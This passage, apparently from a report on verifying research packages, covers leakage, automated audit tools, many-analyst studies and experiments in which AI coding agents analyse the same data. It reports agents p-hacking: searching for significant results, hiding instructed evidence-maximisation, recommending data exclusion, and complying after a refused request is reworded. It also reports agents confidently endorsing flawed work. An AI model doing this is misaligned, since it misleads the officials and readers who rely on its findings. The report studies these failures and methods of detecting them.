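Rescaling, which textbooks often use to illustrate leakage, made almost no difference here. Choosing by test score inflated the result in 92% of datasets. Even an increase of 0.04 could lift a medical screening model over the threshold for use when its true performance falls short.

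The result for random seeds matters especially for packages, because a producer can try ten seeds and pin the one that scores best. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If AUC varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03, picking the best of ten adds about 0.045. A rerun with the pinned seed reproduces this inflated score exactly, but other seeds would probably give a lower one. The effect shrinks as the data grow, and in Roth's tests it had vanished by 5,000 records.

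Choosing features on all the data also had little effect in most datasets. This differs from the textbook example because most of the datasets had far fewer features per record. Roth's median dataset had 18 features and 1,901 records, whereas the textbook's had 100 features for every record. In 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten records, the average increase was 0.018. Genetics and brain imaging often have far more features than people, so the textbook example is a better guide to those fields.

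Roth split his datasets in half at random, and all the effects he could test in the second half matched those in the first. But he used only tabular data, so the ranking may not hold for images or text. His experiments also didn't include features that give away the outcome, and these can have a much larger effect. Korkmaz simulated 40 people with three measurements each, and a correct analysis gave an AUC of 0.54. Adding a column calculated from each person's outcomes raised the AUC to 0.92, even though he kept each person's records together when dividing the data.

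### Language models that already know the outcome

Leakage can also come from a language model used in the analysis. Suppose a producer uses a model to predict from 2019 company reports which companies closed by 2022. If the model's training text included news from 2023, its predictions may draw on reports of the closures. The producer can divide her data correctly by date and still have this problem, because the leak occurred when the developer trained the model. If the package stores the model's answers, every rerun will reproduce the inflated accuracy.

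The cleanest test is to run the model, without internet access, on events that happened after its training data end. There may be few such events, and the producer may have to wait for more. She could instead remove names and dates from the reports. If accuracy falls sharply, the model was probably relying partly on memorised information, although the names may also have provided legitimate information, such as the industry. A third option is to give the model only a company's name and ask whether the company closed. If its answers are better than chance, the training data probably contained information about the outcome, but a result no better than chance doesn't rule out leakage, because details in the full report may still allow the model to identify the company.

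A model that only sorts trainees' former occupations into categories poses less risk, because it isn't predicting anything. The producer should still withhold the trainees' later earnings from it.

### Automated detection

Few checkers have time to read an entire program for such errors, so researchers have built tools that look for them. These tools can miss errors and flag sound work. Some studies report false alarms as a share of all flags and others as a share of all sound items, and the two rates can differ greatly.

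Samsonau's tool, scicode-lint, sends a small language model 66 prepared questions about each file of code, such as whether the program rescales the data before separating the test set. The tool takes one to two and a half minutes per file. The other results in the table come from *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, which tested a larger AI auditor on scientific programs and tables of data.

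| Test | Faults detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| scicode-lint: preprocessing leakage in notebooks labelled by people | 100% | 35% of flags |
| scicode-lint: repeated use of test data in the same notebooks | 18% | 20% of flags |
| scicode-lint: code from 17 published papers | Not measured | 46% of flags not confirmed |
| AI auditor: scientific programs, any of eight readings | 72.8% | 36.0% of correct programs |
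| AI auditor: tables with planted errors, any of four readings | 46.4% | 2.9% of clean tables |
| Checks written from the tables' documentation | 65.7% | None |

Scicode-lint was best at detecting preprocessing leakage, which includes the rescaling that Roth found nearly harmless. It detected few cases where test data were used repeatedly, which can inflate results much more, and no overlap between training and test data. In an earlier set of published papers, another language model classified only 5 of scicode-lint's 21 most serious findings as valid. About three quarters of the papers in that set had at least one confirmed problem, but many of the problems, such as slow code, wouldn't change a result. Tools that trace how data move through a program can be more precise. Samsonau cites one with 93% precision, but it covers few kinds of error.

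The AI auditor's results depended heavily on its instructions. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* used 231 programs, each written as one step of a larger research problem. When the instructions began with the whole problem, the auditor flagged 87.7% of defective programs but also 68.7% of correct ones, sometimes because they did not solve the whole problem. Naming the step as the task reduced these rates to 72.8% and 36.0%.

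Even the lower false-alarm rate creates a lot of work. Suppose a journal audits 1,000 programs, of which 200 are defective. At these rates, the auditor would flag 146 of the defective programs and 288 of the correct ones, so only about a third of its flags would be right. About 10% of the programs it didn't flag would still be defective, compared with 20% of all the programs audited. The flags can help a journal decide where to send an expert, but they aren't enough to approve or reject a paper.

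Some apparent false alarms may be correct. In a separate test on reported results, the auditor flagged 12 of 74 supposedly clean items, and 8 of those 12 had real defects that the study's designer had introduced by accident. The designer also planted 74 faults, 25 of which were wrong numbers entered consistently in the report, results file and log. Comparing these files caught none of the 25, while the auditor flagged 23, usually by working out the answer from the code. Rerunning the code missed only four of the 74 planted faults, because the correct outputs were close to zero and the difference fell within the tolerance.

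The documentation-based checks and the AI auditor found different errors in the data tables, and together they flagged 112 of the 140 faulty tables. The auditor, for example, flagged a radius in the wrong unit as physically impossible. But it flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows, a common source of leakage, even though a few lines of ordinary code can find exact duplicates.

Korkmaz's software, bioLeak, instead looks for suspicious patterns in a model's results. It searches for near-identical records and for features that predict the outcome too well, and it tests whether the model still beats chance with shuffled outcomes. In the textbook example, an analyst who shuffled the class labels and repeated all the steps would again get an error rate of about 3%. Shuffled labels can't be predicted, so she would know something was wrong.

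A checker can shuffle the outcomes and rerun the analysis without understanding the code, provided that the package starts from data collected before the features were chosen. Shuffling won't expose every type of leakage, because it also breaks the link between the outcome and a feature that reveals it. A model that relies on such a feature, like attendance, would fall to chance and appear sound. The checker should also go through the list of features and check when each one becomes known.

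### Agreement with older software

Another way to look for bugs is to compare a new program with an older, trusted one. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues that OpenAI published in July 2026, describes eight projects in which researchers used AI agents to repair, speed up or rewrite scientific software. It also explains how each team checked the agents' work.

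In one project, an agent rewrote bayesm, a statistics package used in marketing research, and added a newer method called HART. The new version's predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the original's, and someone who checked only that figure would have accepted the program. But the averages for 11 of 14 coefficients differed by more than the team's chosen tolerance. The agent had used one fixed constant for all the coefficients, whereas the original method adjusts each one according to its own scale.

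The agent also added new sampling methods to bayesm, which estimate a quantity by drawing many possible values for it. One defect made the program take small steps where it needed large ones and vice versa. The first tests missed this because all their quantities had similar ranges. Another defect biased a quantity that the team's comparison of averages did not cover. The team found it with simulation-based calibration, which requires no older software. A researcher repeatedly chooses a true value at random, simulates data from it and runs the program on the data. If the program is correct, the true value is equally likely to fall at any rank among the program's draws. The ranks were visibly skewed until the team fixed the defect.

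Matching an old program's output closely can also preserve its mistakes. In another project, a team replaced a standard tool that inserts known mutations into genetic data to test other software. The old tool left a detectable artifact in the data, and the new one almost eliminated it. Matching the old output exactly would have kept the artifact.

The checks can also be wrong. In the same project, a faulty test led the agent to change code that had not caused the problem. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), the company's summary of the report, says agents could not reliably judge whether their work was scientifically valid and often expressed confidence in work with clear errors. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* quotes one project leader, Philip Ewels, who calls agents "eloquent, convincing, and confidently wrong in ways that are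 easy to miss". He never let them judge their own accuracy and built a separate set of tests instead.

The participants selected and described these eight projects themselves, and Li and colleagues did not independently reproduce every result. We can't infer from these projects how often agents make such errors, but the bayesm case is well documented because the team published the defects and the tests that exposed them.

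A programmer could test the job-training package in a similar way. She could create artificial trainees whose earnings rise by exactly 10% because of the scheme, then check whether the program returns about 10%. She could also make motivated people in the artificial data both more likely to enrol and better paid, to check whether the program's estimate wrongly counts the effect of motivation as an effect of training. If the program returns 15%, the code or the method is wrong, even though the package still prints 4.2 when the official runs it on the real data.

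## Experiments in which many human teams analysed the same data

A program can be free of bugs and leakage, run on complete data, and still print a number that another competent analyst would not have obtained. The reason is analytic flexibility, the freedom to choose among several defensible ways of analysing the same data. Even a simple study offers plenty of it. Here are six choices that the job-training evaluation might involve:

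| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Which trainees to count | Everyone who enrolled | Only those who finished |
| Period of earnings | The whole following year | The last month of that year |
| People with no earnings afterwards | Count them as zero | Leave them out |
| Comparison group | Match on past earnings | Match on past occupation |
| Very high earnings | Keep them | Cap them |
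| Age | Adjust for it | Don't adjust |

If an analyst can combine these options freely, there are 2⁶, or 64, possible analyses. Most packages contain one.

### How choosing an analysis produces false positives

Suppose the scheme has no effect, and the model runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of giving a significant result by luck. The chance that none is significant is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance that at least one is significant is 64%.

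Analyses of the same dataset are not independent, because they mostly use data from the same people. If one gives a high estimate by chance, the others probably will too. With normally distributed test statistics and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the chance of at least one significant result falls to about 42%. With a correlation of 0.9, it is about 15%, still three times the nominal 5%. The average false positive rate stays at one in 20 regardless of the correlation, but when analyses are correlated, many datasets produce no false positives and a few produce several.

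P-hacking is running many analyses and reporting only a significant one. People can do this without quite realising it, and rerunning the reported analysis can't reveal it. Gelman and Loken (2014) described a subtler problem, the garden of forking paths, in which the analyst runs only one test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. For example, an analyst studying whether a scheme raises earnings might notice that women's earnings rose more than men's and test the effect only for women. If men's earnings had risen more, the analyst would have tested only men. When the scheme has no effect and the two groups are alike in size and spread, this gives a false positive about 10% of the time (1 − 0.95²). Even a complete log of every run would contain only one, apparently ordinary test.

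### What the teams found

Researchers have measured the effect of analysts' choices by giving many teams the same data and question. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players and 146,028 player-referee pairs. The teams reported their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no relationship and 1.31 means that the odds of a red card are 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest-skinned.

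The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant positive relationship and nine found no significant relationship. The full range exaggerates the disagreement, since 24 of the 29 estimates lay between 1.02 and 1.48, and the highest had a confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66. But a reader who saw one analysis picked at random would have had a 31% chance of seeing one that found no significant relationship.

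The teams had little reason to search for significant results, because they knew that the organisers would publish every analysis. They also reviewed one another's methods, without seeing the results, before finalising their own. They still used 21 different combinations of control variables. One dispute was over whether to control for a player's club and league. The dataset listed only each player's club and league at the time of collection, but players had received their red cards over their whole careers, often at other clubs.

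Brain imaging leaves even more choices to the analyst. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams scans of 108 people making decisions about gambles and asked nine yes-or-no questions about activity in particular brain regions. The share of teams answering yes ranged from about 6% to 84%, according to *The Failure of Blobology*. The teams nearly all agreed where the share was 6%, and disagreed most on five questions to which between 22% and 37% answered yes. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* reports a more recent experiment using a different technique, which measures brain activity with infrared light. At least 80% of the 38 groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses.

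Menkveld and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment in finance, with 164 teams, and also found wide variation. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) say that these earlier projects had little success in explaining the variation by whether a team's results were computationally reproducible, how peers rated its analysis, or which software it used.

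In one experiment, the organisers tried to record every decision the analysts made. They asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care, using survey data from 31 countries. The teams first reproduced a published result, then designed their own analyses and submitted their plans before running them. The organisers checked each team's code, and correcting the mistakes they found changed some teams' results.

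The teams reported 1,253 estimates. A little over half were not significantly different from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. Some teams gave separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which made 89 conclusions. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, found support for it in 23 and judged that the data could not test it in 12.

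Breznau and colleagues identified 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, such as which countries to include. These decisions and the teams' characteristics explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates. Breznau and colleagues attribute the rest to a "hidden universe" of small, idiosyncratic choices, but such choices may not account for all of it. They also generated 2,304 analyses by computer, with no unrecorded choices, and 23 decisions explained only 16% of the variation among those. Presumably the effect of one decision often depended on the others, and 71 teams with numerical results are too few to reveal many such combinations.

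Each of these experiments used a single dataset, which might be unusually difficult to analyse. In SCORE's robustness study, Balazs Aczel and 490 co-authors (2026) had at least five analysts independently reanalyse the data behind each of 100 published papers. The Center for Open Science reports that 34% of the reanalyses gave an effect within 0.05 of the original in Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages, in standard deviations), and 57% gave one within 0.2. The analysts reached the original conclusion in 74% of cases, found no effect or an inconclusive result in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%.

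These tolerances are wider than they sound. Suppose the standard deviation of trainees' earnings is 40% of the average. Then 0.05 is two percentage points, so any estimate between 2.2% and 6.2% would match the reported 4.2%. The wider tolerance would accept anything from a 3.8% loss to a 12.2% gain. An official who will renew the scheme only if it raised earnings by at least 4.0% needs more than agreement about the direction of the effect. Still, it is reassuring that so few analysts found the opposite effect, and the 74% is close to the share of significant estimates that survived Brodeur and colleagues' checks.

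### Whether the teams answered the same question

Critics argue that much of the spread in results comes from vague questions. Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reanalysed the red-card project in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* (2021). According to the summary of the criticism in *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates* (Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò, 2025), some teams asked only whether darker-skinned players receive more red cards, while others asked whether referees are racially biased. These two questions can have different correct answers.

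*A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (Engzell, 2023) makes a similar objection to the immigration experiment. The data contained several measures of immigration and six of policy support, on matters as different as housing and pensions, so Engzell thinks it would have been remarkable if the results had not varied. He adds that most estimates were close to zero, as in the study the teams first reproduced, and that much of the variation was between analyses by the same team.

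In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) put the share of variation between teams at 11.2%. They consider this important because it was enough for the teams to draw conflicting conclusions, and they say variation remained after they allowed for the different measures. They accept that more precise questions might reduce the variation but say nobody yet has the evidence to know by how much.

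Differences between teams account for 11.2% of the variation in results, which weakens the claim that results depend mainly on who does the analysis. The remaining 89% is variation among analyses by the same team. The teams reported an average of 17.5 analyses each, and one reported 124. This variation within teams is less reassuring for someone checking a package, because a producer with the same data could have packaged whichever of its analyses it liked best.

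Teams analysing the same data can get opposite results if they ask different questions. Rohrer and colleagues discuss an experiment by Kowall and colleagues (2025) in which several groups used the same European survey to study marriage and cardiovascular disease. Analyses of people at a single point in time suggested that those who had never married had a lower risk, while analyses that followed people over time suggested a higher risk. One possible explanation is that never-married men are more likely to die after a heart attack or stroke, so a survey at one moment misses those who have died. Averaging the two results would make no sense. The choice of control variables made little difference.

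Telling analysts which method to use doesn't necessarily make their results more similar. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, 146 teams estimated the effect of a policy, first with few restrictions and then with a shared research design. The range of the middle half of the estimates grew from 3.1 to 4.0 percentage points.

Another objection is that some of the analysts made poor choices. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, identify three avoidable pitfalls that they say contributed to the variation in these experiments. But Silberzahn and colleagues found a similar spread among teams with more and less statistical expertise, and a team's estimate was unrelated to how other analysts rated its approach. Expertise didn't explain the results of the immigration experiment either. Rohrer and colleagues reply that published research isn't necessarily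 done by experts anyway. They think analysts often lack the ability to state exactly what quantity they want to estimate and then find a method that estimates it.

The official can do part of this herself. Suppose she asks for the effect of enrolling on earnings over the whole following year, for everyone who enrolled, including those who earned nothing. This settles the first three choices in the table and reduces the 64 analyses to eight. The other three choices need statistical judgement.

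### Preregistration and blinded analysis

A producer preregisters a study by writing down the planned analysis and depositing it, with a date others can verify, before seeing the outcomes. If the plan is specific and the producer follows it, preregistration prevents both p-hacking and forking paths. A plan to "match trainees with similar people" leaves most of the choices open, but including the analysis program in the plan settles almost all of them.

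Preregistration doesn't make analysts agree. Silberzahn and colleagues say it would not have prevented the spread of results in their experiment, and the immigration teams' results varied widely even though they had all submitted plans in advance. A preregistered result of 4.2% may be honest and still be one of many that careful analysts could have obtained.

The package should contain the dated plan and a list of every departure from it, with reasons. When the data already exist, the date alone proves little, because the producer may have looked at the data before writing the plan. The payroll office could confirm when it released the earnings records. The checker should also ask whether the producer registered other plans, since a producer could register ten and cite only the one that gave the desired result.

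Blinded analysis is useful when the producer needs to work with real records before settling the plan. The payroll office could shuffle only the earnings recorded after the scheme, so that each person has someone else's. The model could then match trainees with comparison people, write its program and test it without learning the result. After the model published a hash of the program to commit to it, the office would supply the true earnings and the program would run on them. The package would include the shuffled file, the hash and the office's record of when it released the true earnings.

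Shuffling also hides problems the producer needs to see, such as earnings that are missing mainly for trainees. If the producer fixes these after seeing the real data, they regain some of the freedom that blinding removed, so the package should show the results before and after the fix. Blinding also fails if the producer can get the real data another way. Even when blinding works, 29 teams could still choose 29 different methods.

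### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

A producer can run every defensible analysis and report all the results, rather than defend a single analysis. This is called a multiverse analysis. A specification curve plots the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each. The job-training package would need a table of all 64 estimates and a program in which the six choices are settings.

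The analyses are correlated, so counting the significant results is not a valid test. The program can allow for this by shuffling who counts as a trainee and rerunning all 64 analyses, a thousand times. If 30 of the real analyses are significant, and only 2% of the shuffled datasets give 30 or more, luck is an unlikely explanation. Motivation could still explain the result, because it may bias all 64 analyses in the same way.

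In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed the immigration experiment and reported that teams in favour of immigration had obtained more positive estimates than teams opposed to it. They attributed about two-thirds of the difference to five choices of research design. This contradicted the 2022 finding that researchers' attitudes didn't explain the results. Borjas and Breznau argued that the earlier analysis missed the effect of attitudes because it controlled for research design, through which attitudes influenced the estimates.

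Auspurg and Brüderl reproduced the new paper's numbers and then disputed its conclusion in a preprint, *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*. Borjas and Breznau had compared teams within categories based on their academic disciplines. Four teams were alone in their categories, so they had no comparison and dropped out of the estimate. Their results contradicted the hypothesis, and including them made the effect statistically insignificant. Auspurg and Brüderl call the exclusion a coding error. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about the dispute, quotes their specification curve of 84 analyses. The effect was indistinguishable from zero in 81 of them and significant only in Borjas and Breznau's preferred analysis and two close variants.

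However, critics also choose which analyses to include. Silberzahn and colleagues point out that a journal is unlikely to publish a reanalysis unless it contradicts the original, which gives critics a reason to look for a different result. The four missing teams are stronger evidence than the count of 81 because anyone with the data can check whether they dropped out.

A multiverse contains only the choices its author thought of. Breznau and colleagues warn that it starts from one team's way of working and may miss what other teams would do. A multiverse also treats every analysis as correct. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* states this assumption openly. In the job-training example, half of the 64 analyses count only people who finished the course. If the official wants to know about everyone who enrolled, those 32 results are irrelevant,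 even if they agree closely.

She should therefore look first at the eight analyses that answer her question. If they all give between 4.1% and 4.6%, the remaining choices don't affect her decision. If the four that match on past earnings give about 4.2% and the four that match on past occupation give about 1%, she can ask a statistician which of the two is better to match on.

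## Experiments in which many AI agents analysed the same data

Experiments with many human analysts take so much work that researchers have run only a few, but AI agents can do similar work in hours. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) repeated the design of Menkveld and colleagues' finance experiment with 150 agents, which took about 25 hours and cost $1,558. The original took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work. Experimenters can also change an agent's instructions while keeping the data and the question fixed, which is hard to do with people.

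### Disagreement between agents with the same instructions

Agents disagree even when nobody tries to influence them. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models 12 years of public appointment records from New Brunswick, Canada. Each model had to write code that identified reappointments and estimated whether the reappointment rate was related to the number of appointments a department made. Cui and Alexander ran each combination of model, prompt style and temperature ten times, for 480 attempts in all.

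The estimated slopes differed in size and even in sign, and identical settings sometimes gave different results at temperature 0. Most slopes were not significant, which matched a human analyst's result. Readers of different runs would therefore usually have reached the same conclusion. Much of the variation came from how the data were prepared, such as how the program broke ties when sorting records or whether it kept records with no department name. Written reports rarely mention such choices. The models had to write their code without seeing its output, so results from agents that can inspect and revise their work might vary more or less.

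Gao and Xiao's agents, which could revise their analyses, ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They analysed ten years of trading in a fund that tracks the US stock market. Each agent tested six hypotheses about yearly trends, such as whether trading volume had changed. The middle half of the estimates spanned 0.4 percentage points a year for one hypothesis and 10.7 for another.

The choice between counting shares and counting dollars explained 95% of the variation in the estimates of the trend in trading volume. Agents that counted shares typically found a fall of 4.6% a year, while agents that counted dollars typically found a rise of 6.1%. Both can be true if the price of a share rose, so these agents were answering different questions. Other disagreements were harder to reconcile. Among agents that judged market efficiency by how well one price change predicts the next, the typical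 trend was +1.6% a year if they ignored the sign of that relationship and −0.6% if they kept it.

### Steering agents with beliefs and instructions

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, which removes disagreements like the one between shares and dollars. The datasets were the red-card data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and US election surveys. Some agents received neutral instructions, and others were told that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible. Two further groups were told to search for supporting evidence. The more extreme version of this instruction was to maximise that evidence and not to mention doing so in the report.

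The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most extreme instructions than under the sceptical ones, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

An AI auditor read the full transcript of each of the 4,946 runs, including the code and its output, and passed 67% of them. It rejected 57% of runs with the most extreme instructions and 23% of runs with neutral ones. This screening narrowed but did not close the gap in conclusions. An auditor that sees only the finished package would probably do worse, because a package, unlike a transcript, usually doesn't record the search.

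Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a stated belief alone could shift the results. They chose four disputed questions: how immigration affects public support for welfare, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, they gave 20 agents one belief and 20 the opposing belief, and told all 40 to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and then chose one to report.

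Agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report positive effects of immigration, and those with anti-immigration beliefs tended to report negative effects. The gap between their average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views in the earlier immigration experiment, though Auspurg and Brüderl dispute whether the gap between those researchers reflects ideology. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the data to break any link between immigration and attitudes. A smaller gap remained between the two groups of agents, which must have come from the agents' choices.

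According to the logs, the two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round and moved apart over the next nine. The gap widened further when the agents chose which model to report. At one point, an anti-immigration agent and a pro-immigration agent obtained almost the same negative estimate. The first treated it as evidence, while the second attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them. Either response could be reasonable on its own.

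An AI reviewer therefore passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and a majority of human reviewers passed 31 of a sample of 40. These reviewers read a summary of the chosen analysis, about as detailed as a published article, and did not see the 99 models the agent had discarded.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a stated belief on agents analysing the same immigration question, and found a different result. An anti-immigration prior changed the agents' methods but not their average estimates or their conclusions. These agents used newer models and did not have to pick one result out of 100, and either difference could explain the discrepancy. It is therefore still unclear how much a user's opinion matters when the user doesn't ask for a particular result.

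When Alizadeh and colleagues explicitly asked Claude Code for findings that supported the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, though its estimates barely changed. The agent had left out the rule it would otherwise have used to draw a conclusion from a set of estimates. A rerun would reproduce all the estimates, so a reader could notice the problem only by comparing the conclusion with the full set.

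| Study | Models | Runs | Data | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and Alexander | Six from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | 480 | Public appointments | Slopes of both signs, mostly not significant |
| Gao and Xiao | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | 150 | Trades in one fund | Opposite trends for volume and market efficiency, depending on the measure |
| Bertran and colleagues | Two Claude and two Qwen models | 4,946 | Red cards, programmers, election surveys | Support 34–66 points higher under the most extreme instructions |
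| Miao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 160 | Four disputed questions | Average effects differed with the assigned belief on all four |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | 20 per agent | Immigration surveys | 19% of Claude's estimates significantly negative, 4% positive; 23% and 16% for GPT |

### Whether agents search for significant results

In the experiments above, nobody knew the true effect, except in the shuffled data. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, ran a more direct experiment on simulated data in which every effect was zero. They asked four leading agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". A valid test chosen in advance would give a significant result 5% of the time. The agents reported one between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. If the analyses were independent,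 an agent would have to try about 15 to reach 54% and about 41 to reach 88%.

Asking agents for a compelling finding encourages them to search for one, and a narrower question leaves less room to search. But some agents also searched in real data. In the immigration surveys, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain itself, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. In data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. Agents sometimes adjusted their P values for the number of analyses they had tried, but this didn't solve the problem because the set of analyses they adjusted for also depended on the data.

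Some evidence of this behaviour comes from ordinary use. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff compare versions of a product. In some sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking techniques such as removing data from unfavourable days. The paper also cites work by Asher and colleagues showing that coding agents that refuse to p-hack may comply when the user rephrases the request, for instance as a search for valid reasons to exclude a date.

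Unlike a person, an agent can start again with no memory of what it found. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct its P value:

1. The agent finishes its analysis and reports a P value, *p*.
2. The checker draws many smaller random samples from the data and runs the agent's code on each. She separates the samples that give a P value of *p* or less from the rest.
3. She gives samples from both groups to fresh copies of the agent, with the original instructions, and records how often they choose the same analysis.

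If fresh copies choose it with probability *a*₁ in the favourable samples and *a*₀ in the others, the corrected P value is

*pa*₁ / (*pa*₁ + (1 − *p*)*a*₀)

Suppose the job-training model's analysis gives a P value of 0.02, and fresh copies of the model choose that analysis in 60% of the favourable samples and 20% of the others. The corrected value is (0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.2), or about 0.058, which is no longer significant at the 0.05 level. If copies chose the analysis equally often in both groups, the P value would stay at 0.02.

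In simulations, this brought the false positive rate down to nearly 5%. The checker needs the same agent and its exact instructions, so a package would have to include the instructions and identify the agent's version. The checker also has to trust the agent's description of its own analysis. The method works poorly if the agent rarely makes the same choice twice, which may happen when the request is vague. It corrects only for the agent's own selection, so it doesn't help if a person ran the agent several times and kept the result they liked.

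### Choosing among many working packages

Each run in Miao and colleagues' experiment took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. At that price, a producer can generate many complete packages and submit one.

Suppose the agent's estimates of the effect of job training average 3.0% and vary between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point. One run would usually fall short of the official's 4.0% threshold. But the highest of five draws from a normal distribution averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of five estimates would typically be about 4.2%. The five runs would cost less than $9. The submitted package would contain real data and working code, and rerunning it would never show the official that there had been four other runs.

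Human researchers can do this too, but five complete analyses would take them weeks. The producer can do this without intending to deceive. She might reject the first four results because each seemed flawed, and stop looking for flaws when she reached a result she expected.

Bertran and colleagues recommend disclosing the exact prompts along with the code and data. If the producer disclosed her prompts truthfully, this would expose an instruction to maximise the evidence, but it wouldn't reveal how many times she used a neutral prompt. The official would need an independent log of every run to find that out, like the one Keita and Homan propose, perhaps kept by the company that provides the agent.

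Preregistration is also harder to rely on. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that once a company has released a model, a researcher can run an analysis with it, inspect the result and revise the analysis immediately. The researcher could therefore try fifty analyses before registering a plan. The paper proposes preregistering for the next model, which the researcher can't yet run. This would suit a study in which the model provides the measurements, such as the occupation categories, but it doesn't stop a producer from trying different comparison groups with existing software. In the job-training case, a blinded analysis would be more effective.

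### Using agents to map the range of results

Because agents can analyse data with little effort, the checker can also use them if she has the data. She can give the data to twenty fresh agents, specify the effect she wants to estimate, and see where 4.2% falls among their answers. If most of the answers were close to 3%, she would have a reason to question the package.

Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's documented method for analysing the red-card data and let them depart from it where they saw good reason to. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original estimate, so the choices the team had left undocumented made little difference to its result.

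Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, the probability that a defensible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. To estimate it, they run agents with opposing and neutral beliefs, keep the analyses that pass an AI review, and calculate the share with results at or beyond the reported one in the same direction. They double this share to account for both directions. In the immigration data, this gave 4,392 analyses for about $100. Of the human teams' reported analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with about 5% expected from a random draw of the agents' analyses.

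Miao and colleagues regard the excess as consistent with selective reporting by the human teams. The excess could also come from methods that the agents didn't use, which appeared in about a fifth of the human analyses.

Gunsilius and colleagues object that the m-value depends on which beliefs the experimenter assigns to the agents. Adding agents with extreme anti-immigration views would make an extreme negative result look more typical without any change in the data. They also report signs that the latest models no longer respond much to prompts that assign beliefs. An m-value also doesn't measure the evidence for an effect, since how typical a result is doesn't determine whether it is correct.

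**Listing the choices directly.** Gao and Xiao noticed that their 150 agents mostly rediscovered the same few choices. They therefore built a system in which one agent lists the possible choices for a published paper's analysis and a second rejects those it considers indefensible. Before any estimates exist, the second agent also decides how to test for significance. A third agent runs the remaining combinations of choices, and a fourth checks its code.

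They applied the system to ten papers from a management journal, at a median cost of $56 per paper. It reproduced the main estimates of all ten. The share of alternative analyses in which the main result kept its direction and remained significant varied widely. It was 78% for one outcome in one paper, below 20% for the main result in six papers, and zero in two of those six. Results usually kept their direction but often lost significance. In five papers, the authors had claimed that a result was robust in some respect, but their own data did not support this.

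These shares depend on an AI model's judgement of which analyses are defensible. In three papers, the system rejected a choice that the headline result depended on, and the authors might have good arguments for that choice. Gao and Xiao selected only five of the ten papers at random, so the results don't show how common fragile findings are in the journal. They warn against treating the assessments as automated verdicts.

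*AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* supports this caution. It reports tests of 579 findings from 20 papers that used a large US cancer registry. An agent first reproduced each finding, then changed one analytical choice at a time and judged whether the conclusion survived. The agent flagged 55 findings (9.5%) as seriously sensitive to some choice. Experts reviewed ten of these flags and decided that nine did not show that a defensible alternative choice would change the finding in an important way. The tenth needed further review.

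The low rate of flags is encouraging, although many of the findings are simple descriptions, such as the average age at diagnosis, which leave an analyst few choices. Changing one choice at a time can also miss a conclusion that fails only when two choices change together. The expert review is more worrying for anyone who wants to use agents as critics, because nine of the ten flags reviewed were mistaken, although ten is a small sample. An official who received a list of 55 objections to the job-training package would need a statistician to tell which mattered.

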